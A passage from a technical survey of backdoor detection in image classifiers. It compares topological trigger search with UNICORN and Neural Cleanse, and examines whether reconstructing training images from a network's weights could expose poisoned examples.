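The topological loss assumes that a real trigger is in one piece, and R(m) assumes that it is small. Both assumptions are reasonable for physical attacks. An attacker can stick a patch on an object, but most image-wide triggers would require changing the whole scene, as Reese and colleagues note in discussing object detectors. Hu and colleagues acknowledge an exception, a coloured filter over the camera lens.

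A separate search handles filters. A small network takes each pixel's colour and position and outputs a new colour, and the search adjusts this network until the image's label changes. The objective keeps the label-flipping and diversity losses but has no topological term. The final classifier uses features of both the patch and filter candidates, so some of the success on rounds 2 and 3 may come from this second search. The ablations do not measure its contribution.

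An independent comparison in *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) included triggers other than patches. It tested the topological method on 20 trojaned photograph classifiers for each of three attacks. The table gives the number detected.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | TopoTrigger | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| Colour filter | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 8 | 9 | 18 |

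Each method wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. The low score on filters suggests that the test included only the patch search, so it may be unfair to the complete method. It still shows that the patch search misses much the same kinds of trojans as Neural Cleanse.

UNICORN does better by learning a transformation of the image, together with its inverse, and searching for a mask in the transformed version. A filter changes every pixel, but the change may be small in the right representation. UNICORN still assumes a small trigger, since by default it limits the mask to 10% of the transformed space. It takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

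Blended triggers also cover the whole image and violate the assumption, but the patterns that the topological search found for a blended trigger worked on 91.7% of test images, nearly as many as for a patch (92.5%). A compact pattern can apparently activate some blended backdoors even though it looks nothing like the attacker's trigger. The success rates were only 60% to 71% for filters, warps and colour reduction.

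The topological loss most directly penalizes scattered triggers. Suppose the trigger is 16 opaque pixels, far apart on an otherwise empty mask. One piece is exempt and each of the others adds 1, so the loss is 15, or 150 after multiplying by its weight of 10. L_flip is a probability, so changing the label can lower the objective by at most 1. The search would therefore move away from the true trigger even if it started there, unless a few neighbouring pixels were enough to activate the backdoor. Hu and colleagues don't report a test on scattered triggers.

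A search that assumes the wrong kind of trigger can also identify the wrong target class with high confidence. *GARD* (2026) tests InverTune, a defence for CLIP models that uses a localised patch to identify the target class. With a local trigger whose target was "banana", InverTune correctly identified that class, which accounted for 76% of predictions. With an image-wide trigger and the same target, it identified "screen", with 73% of predictions. The backdoor itself worked, since the image-wide trigger succeeded 94% of the time.

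### Topology of pixels and of neurons

Zheng et al. and Hu et al. both use persistent homology, but for different purposes. Zheng et al.'s correlation method treats neurons as points and measures how a network behaves, while Hu et al.'s trigger search treats pixels as points and uses persistent homology to express an assumption about what attackers do. The correlation method doesn't use the trigger's shape, so an image-wide trigger violates none of its assumptions, although such triggers often leave weaker signatures. The trigger search does depend on the shape, but it gives the defender a pattern to examine and test.

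The two uses also differ greatly in how much computation they need. A 32-by-32 mask has only 3,969 elements (pixels, links between neighbouring pixels, and small squares), compared with up to hundreds of millions in the correlation method, so a computer can recalculate the mask's topology at every step of a search. Wang, Mei and colleagues considered adding Zheng and colleagues' features to their own trigger search, but found that extracting them from one ResNet-18 took 373 seconds. At that rate, a 30-step search would take more than three hours for a single candidate.

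## Reconstructing training images from a classifier's weights

Every trigger search assumes something about the trigger's form. A defender who could recover the training data would not need such an assumption, because the poisoned examples contain the trigger. Haim and colleagues did not test their reconstruction method on trojaned classifiers, so claims about what it could reveal about a backdoor are inferences.

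### How training examples end up in the weights

The classifiers in their experiments output a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other. The training images are x₁, …, xₙ, their labels are yᵢ = 1 or −1, the weights are θ, and the score for an image x is Φ(θ; x). The product yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) is positive when the network classifies example i correctly, and it grows with the network's confidence. The margin is the smallest of these products over the training set, and the examples whose product equals it are on the margin.

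Training keeps changing the weights even after the network classifies every example correctly. The standard loss for two classes, the logistic loss, is log(1 + e^(−q)) for an example whose product is q. It approaches zero as q grows but never reaches it, so raising q always lowers the loss. Nearly all of the remaining improvement comes from the examples with the smallest q. The loss at q = 5 is about 150 times as sensitive to a change in the score as the loss at q = 10. If the weights then grow until both values double, the ratio rises to about 22,000. In the long run, only the examples on the margin affect the direction in which the weights grow.

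Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, turned this into a theorem, and Ji and Telgarsky strengthened it in 2020. The weights grow without limit, but under certain conditions their direction, meaning the ratios between them, settles down. It approaches a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

Finding the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 amounts to finding the largest margin for weights of a fixed size. A stationary point satisfies the problem's first-order conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) but need not be the best solution. For linear classifiers it is the best one, as Lyu and Li note, while a deep network can settle on a smaller margin than the largest possible. That doesn't matter for reconstruction, which uses only the first-order conditions. The most important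 of them is the stationarity equation:

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

The gradient ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) lists how much a small change to each weight would change the score for image i. Each training example has a multiplier λᵢ, which is never negative and is zero if the example is not on the margin. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients, each of which depends on one training image.

### The conditions of the theorem

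The network has to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a number c multiplies the score by a fixed power of c. In a three-layer network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, doubling every weight multiplies the score by 8. Biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums, break this property in every layer but the first. If all the weights double, a second-layer bias also doubles, but the rest of that neuron's sum quadruples. Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer and add it back afterwards, also break it. ResNet-18, the network used in most of the topological experiments, has them.

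The loss must also be of a suitable type, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy, its counterpart for more than two classes. At some point in training, the total loss has to fall below a threshold, which for the logistic loss can be ln 2, or about 0.69. An example with a score of zero contributes ln 2 by itself, and a misclassified example contributes more, so a total below the threshold guarantees that the network classifies every training example correctly.

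The remaining condition, that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps and runs forever, is the least realistic. Lyu and Li also prove a version for steps of ordinary size, but only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks. In practice, training approaches the limit slowly. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits and measured the margin after rescaling the weights to a standard size. With a constant learning rate, the margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. A learning rate that rose as the loss shrank brought it to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes, so the first network had been far from its limit.

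The choice of optimiser also matters because it can change the stationarity equation. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the theorem to a family of other training methods and finds that each maximises a margin relative to its own measure of the weights' size. Someone who didn't know how a network was trained could therefore be solving the wrong equation.

### Searching for images that solve the equation

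For anyone who holds a trained network, θ is known and the images and multipliers are the unknowns. The number of training images is also unknown, so Haim and colleagues create m candidate images, at least twice as many as they think there were, and label half of them 1 and half −1. The candidates start as random noise. A computer then adjusts them and their multipliers to minimise

L = α₁‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖² + α₂ Σ max(−λᵢ, 0) + α₃L_prior

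The first term measures the mismatch between the real weights and those the candidates would produce. The second penalises negative multipliers. The third penalises pixel values outside the permitted range, which is the method's only assumption about what the images look like. In the image experiments, α₁, α₂ and α₃ were 1, 5 and 1. Extra candidates do no harm, because they can take a multiplier of zero or duplicate another candidate.

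The loss does not require any candidate to be on the margin, because the margin of a real network is unknown. The theorem's margin of 1 applies only to weights of one particular size, and a real network's weights have some other size. The stationarity equation holds at any scale if the multipliers are rescaled to match, so it does not require a known margin.

ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so a small change to a candidate image usually leaves the slopes unchanged and gives the search no direction to follow. Haim and colleagues therefore replace the abrupt step between 0 and 1 with a smooth curve when they calculate gradients.

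The weights might hold enough information to recover the training images because, by a rough count, they give more equations than there are unknowns. For colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the main network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which gives one equation. Five hundred such photographs have about 1.5 million pixel values, and even 1,000 candidate images with their multipliers come to only 3.1 million unknowns. This makes recovery plausible but doesn't guarantee that only the true images fit.

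### What the experiments recovered

Haim and colleagues first tested the method on points in a plane, where the results are easy to see. They placed 20 points around a circle with alternating labels and trained a three-layer network with 1,000 neurons per layer to classify them. They then started the search from 100 random candidates. The search recovered all 20 training points with slight errors, but also produced some stray points. To clean up the result, they discarded candidates with multipliers below 5 and merged those that nearly coincided.

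In the image experiments, one network learned to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and another learned to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. Each network had three layers and was trained on 500 images for a million passes, which brought the loss down to a few millionths. The networks classified 88.0% of test digits and 77.6% of test photographs correctly, so they had done more than memorise their training images.

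The search ran 100 times per network with different settings, producing 1,000 candidates each time. Each run took about half an hour on one graphics processor, or around 50 hours for all 100. The 45 best reconstructions from each network are noisy but recognisable, and most of them closely resemble particular training images.

Haim and colleagues plotted each training image's score from the network against its similarity to its best reconstruction. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares the structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The good reconstructions, with an SSIM above 0.4, were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. Reconstructions were better for networks trained on 50 or 100 photographs than for those trained on 500, and worst for those trained on 1,000.

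The method also worked when some of the theorem's assumptions did not hold. It still gave good reconstructions from a network with biases in every hidden layer and from one trained on small batches of images. Cutting training from a million passes to 10,000 made little difference, even though the digit network still misclassified some of its training images at that point.

Reconstruction was more sensitive to the network's starting weights. The main experiments started the first layer's weights unusually close to zero. With ordinary starting values, the reconstructions were poorer, even from networks trained on only 10 or 50 photographs. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, proved harder to reconstruct from, and the experiments did not cover them.

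### Comparison with model inversion

Haim and colleagues ran model inversion on the same networks, searching for inputs with the highest or lowest possible scores. For the 20 training points in the plane, it found the 7 that lay at peaks or troughs of the score. It missed the other 13 because they lay on slopes, where the search keeps moving.

Inversion recovered no recognisable training examples from networks trained on images. It generated 40,000 inputs per network from many starting points and settings, but most converged to a few similar, blurry pictures that probably represent the average of each class. Inversion optimises each input separately, and only for an extreme score, whereas reconstruction searches for a set of images that together account for millions of weights.

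They also checked whether the images were simply visible in the first layer, where each neuron has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as a picture. At most 3 or 4 of the 1,000 neurons resembled a training image.

### Choosing the good reconstructions

The search leaves 100,000 candidates per network, many of them noise. Haim and colleagues picked out the good ones by comparing the candidates with the training set. For each training image, they found the most similar candidate, averaged it with any others that were nearly as similar, and measured how close the average was to the original. They then ranked the results and displayed the best.

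This is a fair way to show that the weights contain the images, which was the aim, but it is weaker evidence of what someone without the training set would recover. An auditor with a downloaded model would have the 100,000 candidates but no originals to compare them with. The averaging also improves the displayed images, since combining several noisy copies removes some of the noise, and those copies were chosen using the original image.

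The clean-up on the plane used only the multipliers and the distances between candidates, so it did not require the original training points. An auditor could try the same with images, keeping candidates that have large multipliers and recur in runs with different settings, since real training images should recur, unlike noise. The image experiments do not test how well this would work.

### A poisoned example in a linear classifier

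Nobody appears to have published an experiment applying this reconstruction to a trojaned classifier, but a linear classifier is simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose the input has two coordinates. The first represents the content of the image, and the second is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The clean training data are the point (1, 0), labelled positive, and the point (−1, 0), labelled negative. The attacker adds a poisoned point, (−1, 1), by stamping the trigger on a copy of the negative point and labelling it positive.

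The score is the first coordinate times w₁ plus the second times w₂. Both clean points require w₁ ≥ 1, and the poisoned point requires −w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy these conditions are (1, 2), and all three points are on the margin. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is just the input, so the stationarity equation becomes

(1, 2) = λ₁(1, 0) + λ₂(1, 0) + λ₃(−1, 1)

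where the negative point appears as (1, 0) because its label reverses its sign. The second coordinate gives λ₃ = 2, so the poisoned point's multiplier is 2 and all the weight on the trigger comes from it. The first coordinate gives λ₁ + λ₂ = 3. Without the poisoned point, the weights would be (1, 0) and the two clean multipliers would add up to only 1. They have to rise because the poisoned point has negative content and a positive label, which pulls the first weight down by 2.

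At test time, the trigger raises the score of (−1, 0) from −1 to 1. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) show in *MM-BD* that something similar holds in any linear classifier. If the classifier labels an image correctly by at least some margin, and labels the stamped image as the target class by at least the same margin, the trigger alone must contribute at least twice that margin, because it has to cancel the original score and then add an equally large one for the target class.

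*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result about triggers that use a direction in which clean data never vary, such as pixels that are always black. If the poisoned example consists of the trigger alone, the best linear classifier splits into two independent parts, one learned from the clean data and one from the poison. On clean inputs, it behaves exactly like a classifier trained without the poison. The poisoned point in the example also has ordinary content, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly, but the weights split in the same way.

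However, the auditor sees only the weights (1, 2), which other training data could also have produced. A classifier trained without a trojan on a single positive example at (0.2, 0.4) would have the same maximum-margin weights, with a multiplier of 5. The auditor can recognize the second coordinate as a trigger only if they already know that clean inputs have a 0 there.

The same ambiguity arises when there are several poisoned examples, because a linear classifier's weights contain only their weighted sum. Suppose the attacker stamps a trigger δ on two images, a and b, in a corner where both are black. Their contribution to the weights is

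λₐa + λ_b b + (λₐ + λ_b)δ

Infinitely many pairs of images give the same sum, so the auditor can't recover a and b. The trigger is easier to make out than either image because the patch is identical in both and adds up, while the two digits blur together. A blurred sum might be good enough for finding a trigger.

Adding layers does not help recover individual training examples if the network stays linear. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, show that the stationarity equation for a two-layer linear network still fixes only the weighted sum of the examples. They also prove that networks whose activations raise their input to the third power or higher can reveal the individual examples on the margin, given enough neurons and suitable data.

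### From the linear example to a network

Part of the linear argument carries over to the ReLU networks that Haim and colleagues studied. The gradient of the score with respect to a first-layer neuron's incoming weights is the image multiplied by a number that reflects how much the neuron affects the score for that image. The stationarity equation therefore makes each first-layer neuron's weights a weighted sum of the training images on the margin. Because different neurons respond to different images, a network with 1,000 first-layer neurons holds 1,000 different mixtures of the same images. This helps to explain why the search can separate the images when a linear classifier's single mixture is not enough. The mixing also explains why so few neurons look like a training image on their own.

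If the trigger covers pixels that are zero in every clean image, as the corner pixels in MNIST usually are, clean images contribute nothing to the weights on those pixels. Only stamped images contribute, and they all have the same patch, so each first-layer neuron's weights on those pixels should be a scaled copy of the trigger. An auditor could look for this pattern without reconstructing any images.

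This is a deduction from the theorem, and it holds exactly only in the limit of infinite training. Training on clean images never changes the weights on pixels that are always zero, so those weights keep their random initial values. The copy would be easiest to see in networks initialized with very small weights. In photographs, where no pixel is always black, the clean images would add their own content on top of the trigger.

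### Whether poisoned examples lie on the margin

Reconstruction can recover a stamped image only if that image influenced the final weights, and according to the theorem, only images on the margin do. A linear classifier with a backdoor must have at least one poisoned example on the margin. If every poisoned example had a multiplier of zero, the weights would also solve the maximum-margin problem for the clean data alone. That problem has only one solution in the linear case, so the classifier would be identical to one trained without the poisoned examples and would have no backdoor.

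The argument is weaker for deep networks, because they can have many stationary points, but it holds when the trigger covers pixels that are zero in all the clean data. If no stamped image were on the margin, every first-layer weight on those pixels would be zero in the limit. The patch would then have no effect on the network's output, so the backdoor couldn't work.

Both arguments require only one poisoned example to be on the margin, though, so the others may be off it. If the linear example also includes a more extreme negative point, (−2, 0), and its stamped copy, (−2, 1), labelled positive, the weights become (1, 3), because the trigger must now offset a score of −2. The new stamped point is on the margin with a multiplier of 3, while the old one, (−1, 1), now scores 2 and drops out of the sum. In a linear classifier, a fixed trigger adds the same amount to every image's score, so the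 hardest images to flip are those that most strongly resemble their original class. In the digit example, reconstruction would therefore be most likely to recover stamped versions of the clearest 9s.

Experiments on how networks learn triggers give some reason to expect that most poisoned examples end up off the margin. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) finds that, for all nine attacks it tests, the training loss falls much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the first few passes. A low loss means a score far from zero. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a larger comparison, finds the same pattern in most cases, but with BadNets the network sometimes learns the poisoned examples more slowly than the clean ones. Neither result settles where the examples end up, since an example learned early can still have one of the smallest margins after a million passes.

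Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, measured the scores more directly. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, labelled those images as one class, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. Among networks that had not trained on a given stamped image, those that had trained on more of the other stamped images gave it the attacker's label more confidently. Scores on clean images did not change. In an attack that poisoned 5% of the data, further stamped images no longer raised the scores. An attacker who poisons many images may therefore push most of them away from the margin. This is only indirect evidence about which training examples would be on the margin, because the networks had ordinary training and the results concern images that were left out of it.

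*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use a stronger trigger in training than at test time. In the linear classifiers it analyses, a stronger training trigger moves the poisoned examples deeper into the target class, where they produce very little gradient. Beyond a certain strength, the attack becomes less successful and accuracy on clean data improves. The paper reports the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

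Their classifiers include a penalty on large weights, so they never reach the limit that the margin theorem describes. In that limit, the poisoned point stays on the margin but has a smaller multiplier. If the trigger in the original three-point example has a strength of 4 in training, the poisoned point is (−1, 4), the weight on the trigger falls from 2 to 0.5, and the multiplier falls from 2 to 0.125. A trigger of strength 1 then raises the score of (−1, 0) only to −0.5, so the backdoor fails. An auditor who discarded candidates with small multipliers, as Haim and colleagues did on the plane, might discard this one.

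### What an auditor might find

Suppose the method recovered a 9 with a trigger patch in the corner from a trojaned classifier of odd and even digits. Each candidate image has a fixed label, so the auditor would see this 9 among the even examples. One such image could be an ordinary labelling mistake, but several with the same patch would be much stronger evidence of a trojan.

The number of stamped images recovered would depend on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. If the method recovers 45 of 500 training images, and stamped images are as likely to be recovered as any others, it would recover four or five stamped images when 10% of the data is poisoned. With 1% poisoned, the training set would contain only five stamped images, and the method would have about a 62% chance of recovering none of them. These estimates also assume that the auditor can identify the good reconstructions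 without the originals. Even then, noise could hide a trigger as small as Gu and colleagues' single bright pixel.

Some poisoned images would not look suspicious even in a perfect reconstruction. Khaddaj and colleagues made a backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made the classifier more likely to call them cats. An auditor who recovered the training data would find correctly labelled cats, some wearing hats. The researchers argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature a network has learned. Recovering the data removes the need to guess the trigger's shape, but the auditor still has to decide which features are suspicious.

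The closest published work on trojaned classifiers is MM-BD, a detector by Wang, Xiang and colleagues that uses a form of model inversion. For each class, it searches for the input that maximises that class's score minus the highest score of any other class, starting from 30 random images and keeping the largest value it finds. A class whose maximum is far above the others is probably the target, because repeated training on the same trigger makes the network respond to it very strongly. MM-BD needs no clean images and makes no assumption about the type of trigger.

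The three-point example shows how inversion differs from reconstruction. If the first coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and the trigger from 0 to 1, the highest positive score is 3, at (1, 1), and the most negative is −1, at (−1, 0). This imbalance correctly identifies the positive class as the target. But (1, 1) is a typical positive example with the trigger added, and it was never in the training data. The poisoned example was (−1, 1), which scores only 1. Inversion can expose the target class and perhaps something about the trigger, but it would not show which images the attacker had stamped.

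A direct test of reconstruction would repeat the odd-and-even experiment with a patch on some of the 500 digits, then check whether the stamped images are on the margin and how many the search recovers. At the speed Haim and colleagues report, the search would take only about two days on one graphics processor.

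## Limits of reconstruction from weights

Haim and colleagues recovered training images from small two-class networks trained on at most 1,000 examples. Most of the trojaned networks in the detection experiments had ten or more classes, convolutional layers and far more training images. Later work has extended the method to more kinds of network but has made much less progress on larger training sets. A theoretical analysis from 2025 also casts doubt on whether the recovered images are actual training images.

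### More classes and weight decay

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the method to any number of classes. An image's margin is then the score of its correct class minus the highest other score. A direct extension, with a separate multiplier for every wrong class, failed in their tests, but keeping one multiplier per image, for the highest-scoring wrong class, worked. They trained two three-layer networks, one with two classes and one with ten, each on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, and counted a reconstruction as good if its SSIM with the original exceeded 0.4. They recovered 40 images from the two-class network and 101 from the ten-class one, probably because more classes put more images on the margin. However, the ten-class network classified only 32% of test photographs correctly.

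They also found a way around the margin theorem. Many people train networks with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. With a penalty of strength μ, training minimises Σℓᵢ + (μ/2)‖θ‖², where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Once the gradient of this sum reaches zero,

θ = −(1/μ) Σ ℓᵢ′ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where ℓᵢ′ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the score. The weights are again a weighted sum of gradients, one per training image, but the equation no longer depends on endless training or a particular loss. With weight decay, reconstruction worked on networks with ordinary starting weights, on networks trained to predict numbers, and on a network with one convolutional layer. It recovered nothing from many of the convolutional networks with medium-sized filters.

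Buzaglo and colleagues found that images with a high loss were easier to recover. This may make trojans harder to find by reconstruction, because networks often reach a low loss on poisoned examples. If there are hundreds of stamped images, each one may influence the weights too little to be recovered.

### Classifiers on pretrained features

People with few images often take a large pretrained network, freeze it, and train a small classifier on the features it outputs. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers of this kind, each trained on 100 photographs of food or wildlife. All but one of the two-class classifiers had test accuracy above 95%. They reconstructed the training images' features, then searched for pictures that would produce those features. Many of the best results, at 224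 by 224 pixels, clearly resemble particular training photographs, but weaker ones match only in subject. They also recovered features from classifiers trained on up to 2,000 images.

Reconstruction might not recover a small trigger. The features may encode that a picture shows a pizza without encoding a corner patch precisely enough for the search to reconstruct it. And if the attacker planted the backdoor in the pretrained network, the small classifier's training set might not contain any stamped images.

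Unlike Haim and colleagues, Oz and colleagues found a way to pick out good reconstructions without the training set. Candidates that resemble real images tend to cluster together. They sorted 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters, averaged the candidates in each of the 45 largest, and converted only those averages into pictures, at about half an hour each. Many of the pictures resembled training photographs. Clustering also picked out good reconstructions from a classifier trained directly on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, so an auditor could use it.

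### Symmetric networks

Some networks are designed to give the same output for an image and its mirror image. Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, trained such networks on 10 to 200 handwritten digits and found that the reconstructions drifted towards the average of a digit and its mirrored copies. With 50 digits and left-right symmetry, the mean error was 0.46. Generating the candidate images with a convolutional network, which favours natural-looking images, cut the error to 0.29. The standard method's error on 50 CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.35.

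If a stamped digit were reconstructed as such an average, its corner patch would appear at half strength in two corners. If quarter turns also left the network's output unchanged, the patch would appear at quarter strength in all four.

### Replaying the training run

None of these methods works well on a ResNet. *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimuDy, which imitates the whole training run instead of relying on the final weights alone. It starts with images of random noise and a copy of the network set to its initial weights. It trains the copy on these images and compares the change in the copy's weights with the change in the real network's. It then adjusts the images to bring the two changes closer in direction, and repeats.

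They tested SimuDy on pretrained ResNet-18s fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Training images | Average SSIM | Reconstruction time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | 1.1 hours |
| 50 | 0.20 | 6.1 hours |
| 80 | 0.22 | 12.8 hours |
| 100 | 0.09 | 13.7 hours |
| 120 | 0.12 | 15.4 hours |

On the network trained on 20 images, the method of Buzaglo and colleagues scored only 0.05. Tian and colleagues say that SimuDy recovered about 80 of the 120 images in the largest test, but the average score in that test is far below the 0.4 that marks a good reconstruction in the earlier work. SimuDy must also keep every step of the simulated run in memory, which limits the number of images it can handle.

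SimuDy needs the starting weights, which an auditor would have if the suspect model were fine-tuned from a known public one. Knowing the exact number of training images matters less. When SimuDy used 60 candidates to reconstruct 40 training images, the 20 spare candidates turned into meaningless pictures that had little effect on the weights. With only 20 candidates, some results looked like two training images fused together.

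The reconstructions showed backgrounds poorly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the small effect of backgrounds on the weights. In a trojaned network, however, a corner patch in the background determines the label, so it might be reconstructed more clearly than its surroundings, though they did not test this.

### How many images

The largest training set from which anyone has recovered images with these methods still appears to be the 5,000 photographs in 100 classes that Buzaglo and colleagues used in 2023. The full CIFAR-10 training set is ten times as large. Most of the 5,000 photographs were on or near the margin, but the method reconstructed only a few dozen of them well, or around 1%.

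The network had about 132 million weights, each giving one equation, and the photographs had about 15 million pixel values, so a shortage of equations does not explain that low yield. Such a shortage does limit reconstruction from an ordinary network. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, enough equations for roughly 3,600 photographs of this size. Shen and colleagues point out that recovery is impossible in general when there are more unknowns than equations. It could still work if few images influenced the weights, or if the auditor already knew a lot about what the images looked like.

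### Merging and splitting images

Even with plenty of equations, the true training images may not be the only solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove this for ReLU networks in *No Prior, No Leakage* by constructing other solutions from the true images.

Two images have the same activation pattern if they turn on the same ReLU neurons. For images with the same pattern and label, the stationarity equation depends only on the sum of their multipliers and the sum of the images weighted by those multipliers, so any change that preserves both sums leaves the equation satisfied.

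The merge lemma replaces two such images with one. Suppose images have only two pixels, and the training set contains (2, 0) with multiplier 1 and (0, 4) with multiplier 3. Their weighted sum is (2, 12). A single image at (0.5, 3) with multiplier 4 gives the same sum, so it can replace them.

The split lemma does the reverse, replacing one image with two that together make the same contribution. For example, an image at (1, 2) with multiplier 4 contributes (4, 8). It can be replaced by an image at (1, 5) with multiplier 1 and another at (1, 1) with multiplier 3, which also add up to (4, 8). The new images must lie on opposite sides of the original and keep its activation pattern and classification.

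Merging may barely weaken a trigger. If two stamped 9s merge, the digits blur but the patch stays at full strength, because it is identical in both. Merging a stamped 9 with an ordinary 0 would fade the patch, but those two images are less likely to share an activation pattern. Neither operation can remove a patch from every candidate, because both preserve the weighted average of the images. The equations may have other solutions that these operations do not reach.

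### Solutions far from the real images

The activation pattern usually limits how far a split can move an image. Refael and colleagues prove that this limit disappears for a two-layer network if the training images do not span the input space, meaning that some direction is perpendicular to all of them. For any chosen distance, an alternative training set then exists in which every image is farther than that from every real one. The false images all lie on the margin, so knowing the margin would not help distinguish them from the real ones.

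The condition is easy to meet. Five hundred CIFAR-10 photographs can span at most 500 of the 3,072 dimensions of their pixel space. A set of handwritten digit images never spans its full pixel space, however large the set, because some pixels are black in every image.

A network with two neurons shows how this works. Train it on a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0). One solution of the margin problem is

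Φ(x) = max(x₁, 0) − max(−x₁, 0)

which equals the first coordinate, x₁. Both examples have a multiplier of 1, and neither neuron gives any weight to the second coordinate. The positive example can therefore split into (1, 100) and (1, −100), each with a multiplier of ½. Both still score 1, and their weighted sum is still (1, 0). The same works with a million in place of 100.

The general proof uses the fact that each first-layer neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training images. A direction perpendicular to every training image is also perpendicular to those weights, so moving an image in that direction doesn't change any activation.

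If the second coordinate represents the corner where a trigger might be, this clean network could yield the candidates (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first would look like a stamped image, although no training image had a patch. Restricting pixels to values between 0 and 1 would rule out the second candidate and therefore the split. But Buzaglo and colleagues subtract the average training image before training and allow candidate values from −1 to 1. A pixel that is black in every training image then has the value 0, the middle of the allowed range, so the restriction no longer rules out the false patch.

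Networks with the higher-power activations that Shen and colleagues studied do not have this ambiguity. Their gradient depends nonlinearly on the image, so the two halves of a split no longer cancel. However, for a cubic activation and colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, Shen and colleagues' condition for identifying the images requires at least 4.7 million neurons.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves approximate recovery for wide networks whose first layer stays at random values. Random weights are sensitive to every direction, so any change to a candidate image can be detected. The proof also assumes that every image has the same known length, which rules out distant alternatives. In this setting, images that occupy few dimensions are easier to recover if the search stays within those dimensions.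 For ordinary two-layer networks, the paper estimates the dimensions from the change in the first layer's weights during training, which again requires the starting weights.

### How much prior knowledge matters

Even when false images fit as well as the real ones, a search might still find the real ones, but its success can depend on where it starts. Refael and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 500 random points from a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, then started the search from spheres of various radii. The farther the starting radius was from the true one, the farther even the five best reconstructions were from the training points. The search objective ended between 330 and 332 in every run, so an attacker could not have used it to tell good runs from bad ones.

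Exact alternatives would have an objective of zero, so these runs may not have reached the solutions that the theorem describes. They do show that the result depends heavily on the starting point. A plausible reason is that, in directions perpendicular to the data, the equations only require the candidates' contributions to cancel. Candidates that start near zero in those directions can stay there, while candidates that start far from zero can cancel one another without moving closer to the data.

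In a second experiment, they took the photograph classifier from the 2022 work and adjusted its first-layer biases so that it behaved as if every training pixel had been higher by a fixed amount. They also removed the search's penalty on out-of-range pixels. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions captured only vague features of a few training images. With a shift of 5, reconstruction failed completely. Many of the results looked like averages of several photographs, which is consistent with the merge lemma.

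Refael and colleagues also cite an earlier experimental paper, *Training Data Reconstruction* by Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2025), which found that some starting points produce plausible images that were never in the training set. Knowledge of the data also helps in theory. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that an attacker who knows the exact distribution the data came from can turn an accurate test of whether a given example was in the training set into a reconstruction method.

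An auditor is better placed than a privacy attacker to reconstruct training data. Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the training data by a secret amount as a defence, but anyone who uses the classifier, including the auditor, has to apply the same shift to its inputs, so it can't be secret from them. The auditor probably also has some clean images.

Some kinds of prior knowledge could hide a trigger, however. SimuDy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which raised its average SSIM on 20 images from 0.18 to 0.31. The same penalty would tend to smooth away a trigger such as a single bright pixel or a checkered patch. Starting the reconstruction from real photographs carries a similar risk. When Tian and colleagues did this, traces of the photographs remained in the backgrounds of the reconstructed images, so an auditor who started from clean images might recover a clean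 corner where the trigger patch should be.

### Longer training

Refael and colleagues conclude that networks trained for longer are less susceptible to reconstruction. This seems to contradict the original reasoning that longer training brings the weights closer to satisfying the equations and so makes the images easier to recover.

The conclusion rests on theorems about networks that satisfy the stationarity equation with some remaining error. The guaranteed distance for a split along a direction perpendicular to all the training images is inversely proportional to that error. This distance is a lower bound, so a less thoroughly trained network might allow splits just as large. The paper's experiments don't vary the length of training.

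Experiments that vary the length of training have found that longer training either improves recovery or has little effect. Haim and colleagues found little difference between 10,000 and a million passes. Oz and colleagues report an improvement. In the classifier they tracked, the number of good reconstructions rose after about 1,000 iterations and began to level off at about 2,000, while test accuracy kept improving until 10,000.

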